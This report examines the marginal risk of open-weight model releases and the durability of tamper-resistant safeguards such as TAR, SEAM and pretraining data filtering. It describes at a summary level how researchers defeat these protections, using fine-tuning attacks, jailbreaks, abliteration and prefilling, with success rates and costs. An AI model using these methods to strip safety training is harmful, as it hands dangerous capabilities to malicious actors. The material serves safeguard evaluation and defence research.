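Developers' tests can only give a lower bound on the worst-case capabilities of a new model and its open-weight rivals. OpenAI put much more effort into estimating the worst case for gpt-oss than for its rivals. It didn't fine-tune the rival models, but it used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get past their refusals on Gryphon Free Response. It also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a web-browsing product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate how much browsing could add to an open model. The uneven effort probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, which is the safer error when deciding whether to release a model. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Inkling only to remove refusals, so its estimate of its own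 model's worst case is weaker. A developer that compares its model with rivals without fine-tuning any of them learns even less, because one may improve far more with training than the others.

Benchmark scores also miss some of the marginal risk. A model that runs on cheaper hardware or is easier to fine-tune could give more people access to the same capability. OpenAI acknowledges that its analysis leaves out such factors. Thinking Machines considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, might make harmful capabilities easier to use, and concluded that the model didn't meaningfully widen access.

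More fundamentally, the set A grows with every release. Suppose that the best open-weight model scores 40 on some test, that 60 would be dangerous, and that developers consider an increase of up to 4 points negligible. Five releases in a row could each add 4 points, and the fifth would reach 60 even though every developer had applied the rule correctly.

In its own paper, OpenAI warns that a series of releases could push open-weight models to "high or critical levels" without any single release standing out, so it advises developers to consider absolute risk as well.

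The open-weight baseline in cybersecurity is already rising. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a different index and puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The two measures differ on whether the gap is still closing, but even with a constant gap, the open-weight baseline rises as fast as the closed frontier.

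GLM-5.3 was a large advance, and a test of the marginal risk from its release should have flagged it. Z.ai recognised the danger and held back the weights for two weeks of safety work before publishing them. Baptista and Chen quote an observer who believed that no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased the hacking capability available to malicious actors, but noted that defenders can use it too. Since then, any developer whose model is no better at hacking than GLM-5.3 has been able to argue that its release adds little, even if the model would have failed the same test in July.

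An absolute limit doesn't move in this way, but once one developer has crossed it, others must still withhold models that would add almost no danger. That is easier to justify when few models have reached the limit, which is a reason to set one before the most capable open-weight models reach it. Outsiders can hold a developer to a limit only if they know what it is, and OpenAI did not publish its biology thresholds.

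## Safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning

If fine-tuning could make a model too dangerous, its developer can withhold it or try to lower the worst-case capability S(θ, B) with a tamper-resistant safeguard, a protection built into the weights that further training can't easily undo. Ordinary safety training doesn't qualify, since a few dollars of fine-tuning removes it. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a developer can at most hope to make removing it onerous.

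### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) developed a prominent method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They assume an attacker who has the weights and can fine-tune for hundreds of steps, but who won't spend a large fraction of what pretraining cost. They don't try to defend against clever prompts.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and gave it a conventional safeguard, which trains the model to produce random internal activations for text on a dangerous subject and its usual activations for other text. By itself, this safeguard looks effective but is easy to undo. The model's score on the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, fell to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After fine-tuning attacks, its score averaged 62%.

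TAR then adds a second stage, which repeats these steps 750 times:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the current model on dangerous material for 64 steps, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop.
2. At several points along the attack, measure how well the safeguard has held.
3. Measure how well the model handles ordinary text when nobody has attacked it.
4. Adjust the original weights to improve both measurements. This is the outer loop.

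In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(a(θ); D_TR)] + λ_keep · L_keep(θ; D_keep)

Here a is a simulated attack, a(θ) is the set of weights it produces, and E is the average over attacks drawn from the training set. D_TR is a collection of dangerous text, and the tamper-resistance loss L_TR is low when the attacked model still handles that text badly. D_keep is a collection of ordinary text, and L_keep is low when the model still handles it well. λ_TR and λ_keep set how much each goal counts, and were 4 and 1 for biology.

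The loss for ordinary text has two parts:

L_keep(θ; D_keep) = E[L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²]

The average E is now over passages x from D_keep. L_LM is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, h_θ(x) is the model's internal activations on x, and θ₀ is the model's weights at the start of the second stage. The squared term penalises the model for processing ordinary text differently than it did with those weights.

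Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The researchers set L_TR to minus the entropy, which rewards the model for remaining highly uncertain about the next token in a dangerous text, even after the attack. This worked better than the more obvious choice of rewarding the model for making the attacker's prediction errors large. With that version, the errors rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack and then fell.

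TAR treats a 64-step attack as a fixed shift added to the weights, because calculating exactly how each original weight affects the attack would take too much computation. It works out a correction at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the result with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default. They varied the data, learning rate, optimiser and batch size, and used both LoRA and full fine-tuning. In this table, general ability is the MMLU score excluding subjects related to the safeguard.

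| Subject | WMDP, unprotected | WMDP, TAR before attack | WMDP, TAR after attacks (average) | General ability, unprotected | General ability, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

The average biology score after attack was at least 61% with each of the four other methods tested. But TAR lowered general ability by an average of 10.6 points. Lowering λ_TR to 1 recovered most of that loss in the biology model but raised the score after attack to 39.9%. TAR did less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 64% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 73% for ordinary Llama.

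### The durability critique

Xiangyu Qi, who had led the 2023 experiments on Llama and GPT-3.5, then retested TAR with a group at Princeton and Google. Their paper, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024), also examined RepNoise, an earlier method that pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

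The group first reran the developers' attacks with the developers' code and settings, changing only the order of the training examples, which they shuffled differently in each of five runs. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks on the biology model failed completely and that a third reached about 45%. In the retest, the most successful run of each attack exceeded 60%. With RepNoise, at two of the three learning rates, the most successful run left the model about as harmful as unprotected Llama 2-Chat.

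Other modest changes made the attacks more reliable. One was to replace the developers' custom training code with a widely used standard program. Another was to use a learning-rate schedule that kept early training stable. TAR had resisted some attacks because the first few steps of fine-tuning produced enormous updates that wrecked the model, and the schedule largely avoided this.

The first TAR model was vulnerable even without fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues put the WMDP questions in Llama's normal chat format and read the full answers, the model's biology score rose from about 25% to over 45%. A corrected model no longer had this weakness, but fine-tuning it on the biology text that TAR was supposed to leave alone restored much of its WMDP score. That text should have contained none of the restricted material, so the restricted knowledge was probably still in the weights.

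The damage to general ability was also greater than the MMLU scores had suggested. On GSM8K, which tests school-level mathematics, the corrected model scored 4.8%, against 74.4% for the original Llama. It often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also complied more often with harmful requests on other subjects, and on one test the rate rose from 4.3% to 18.8%. A developer could hardly release such a model as a general assistant, and a smaller model without the safeguard might be more useful and no more dangerous.

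Qi and colleagues also object to averaging results across attacks. LoRA fine-tuning largely broke TAR, as its developers had already found. But only two of the original 28 attacks used LoRA, so they barely affected the average. An attacker can pick whichever method works, so the strongest attack matters more than the average.

According to the critique, a safeguard doesn't have to stop everyone, but its developers should state which attackers and modifications it is meant to resist. The critique gives the example of a security rating for safes that certifies 15 minutes of resistance to an expert with common burglary tools. Developers who claim that a safeguard withstands deliberate attack should design attacks specifically against it, repeat them with different random seeds, and check several measures of both safety and usefulness.

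### The reply from TAR's developers

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted two of the criticisms and traced each to their own error. The data meant to preserve ordinary ability had contained a lot of the material the model was supposed to lose, which explained the weakness to chat formatting. They announced this and released the corrected model on 14 October 2024 in *tamper-resistance*, their public code repository. They also found that a software component had been overriding their random seeds. As a result, the test attacks had used the same data orders as in training, which made the safeguard look more consistent than it was.

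With the seeds fixed, they too found that results varied at 1,000 steps, but nearly all their attacks gave consistent results at 500. The current version of the paper therefore claims resistance to hundreds of steps rather than thousands. It also concedes that an attacker can eventually bypass the safeguard.

The researchers are optimistic partly because the method can be improved. An earlier version had failed against a two-stage attack, which raised its biology score to 58.7%. After they included a 64-step form of that attack in training, the 500-step form raised the score to only 29.7%. Lengthening the simulated attacks from 8 steps to 64 also made the protection last longer, so a developer can get more resistance by using more computing power. But these gains came from fixing a weakness the researchers already knew about, and outsiders can look for others once the weights are public.

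### Later tests of post-training defences

In independent tests, Che and colleagues used eight methods, including TAR, to suppress dangerous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then attacked the 65 resulting models in 11 ways. Their fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step could raise the WMDP score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR held up best, with its model scoring 36% on WMDP under the strongest attack, while the others scored 57% to 71%. But the TAR model scored 0.12 on a conversation test, compared with 0.78 for the original Llama, so Che and colleagues consider its robustness unremarkable.

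*TamperBench* (2026), by Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, covers more models and searches more thoroughly for effective attacks. The benchmark tests whether models keep refusing harmful requests. Its main experiment ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, trying 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model. A separate AI model or a small trained classifier scored replies from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly they complied. An attack counted only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU, fell by no more than 10%.

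For each of the 21 models, at least one attack scored above 0.74. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences such as TAR. Without the limit on lost ability, some attacks produced models that complied with everything but were too incapable to be much use. These results concern refusals, so they don't show that a model that never learned a dangerous subject could be taught it as easily.

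Hossain and colleagues note that papers introducing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but independent testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.

A safeguard against fine-tuning may also fail against an attacker who doesn't fine-tune. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) tests SEAM, which trains a model so that harmful fine-tuning ruins its general ability, and the refusal version of TAR. The two attacks are abliteration and prefilling, which starts the model's reply with an agreeable opening.

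Across the tests, the attacks raised success rates from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama protected by SEAM, abliteration raised the rate on one set of harmful requests from 2% to 73%. TAR held up better, with the rate on the same set rising from 5% to 26%. Prefilling alone raised success rates much less.

For these figures, the researchers tried 96 variants of abliteration and counted a request as answered if any variant worked, whereas someone who downloads one modified model gets only one variant. With a single variant chosen in advance, the rates were 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR. The TAR results might instead be too low, since the paper gives both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same test on another set of requests. Kuo's team also trained TAR against simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, not the original 64, so its model may have been weaker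 than one produced by the original method.

Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning, which includes abliteration among the attacks a model faces in training and can be added to TAR or SEAM. They report that it cuts success rates by 10% to 20%, which would still leave SEAM's 73% above half. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, an ICML 2026 paper, likewise argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete test, because people who run a model themselves can more easily manipulate its prompts or activations.

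### Filtering the pretraining data

TAR and SEAM are meant to block access to knowledge that a model already has. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with text related to biological threats and some without it.

Their filter first looked for documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords. The stricter version removed all of these, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a small AI classifier in the last phase of training to keep the ones that were probably harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss in the model's ability on unrelated subjects.

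The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times what the post-training defences in the study withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the dangerous knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training defence that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. These results are better evidence that the knowledge was missing than a low score on the released version would be, because there seems to have been little for fine-tuning to restore.

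Filtered models can still use the missing information when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well with the relevant abstract in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right document could read it without the model. This limits the added danger, though a model that explains and applies the document could still help a novice.

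Filtering training data probably works only for some kinds of harm. Other researchers found that removing toxic text didn't reliably make models safer, perhaps because being rude or complying with a harmful request takes no specialised knowledge. Casper and colleagues add that filtering a whole scientific field seems to work better than filtering a niche topic. They also note that OpenAI found its own filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. Filtering out hacking knowledge is harder still, since much of what an attacker needs to know is also useful to a defender. A developer may also discover only after an expensive training run that a filter has failed, and then have to start again.

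O'Brien and colleagues used small models that were not very capable, and measured their knowledge with multiple-choice questions. They acknowledge that stronger attacks might have recovered more knowledge.

### How much credit a safeguard deserves

A developer may want to report a lower worst-case capability because its model has a tamper-resistant safeguard. Suppose the unprotected model scores 70% after fine-tuning and the protected one scores 35%. The 35% is only a lower bound on what fine-tuning can unlock, because the attack used may simply not work on this safeguard. TAR's biology model appeared to resist attacks at first, but it scored above 60% when other people reran them. Until someone has seriously tried to defeat the safeguard, the evaluator should keep 70% as the worst-case estimate.

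A serious attempt to break a safeguard needs testers who know how it works, want it to fail and have time to revise their attacks. They should try abliteration and prompt attacks as well as fine-tuning, and report the most successful attack that leaves the model useful. If the model was trained on filtered data, they should also give it documents or a search tool. OpenAI gave gpt-oss a browser in its biology tests, and a similar set-up would show whether a filtered model is dangerous once it can look things up.

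Evaluators should also convert training steps into dollar costs. The 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $100. OpenAI imagined an attacker with a seven-figure budget, which is at least $1 million, or roughly 10,000 times as much. A few thousand more steps would add little to the cost.

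O'Brien and colleagues think that good training data may be the greater obstacle. WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and genuinely hazardous data might be harder to assemble. The expense could deter an amateur, but it is within the seven-figure budget. OpenAI also used o3 to prepare some of its biology data, which suggests that AI can reduce the cost. The *Deep Ignorance* result therefore supports a lower estimate for attackers without specialist data or much expertise, but much less so for a well-funded team.
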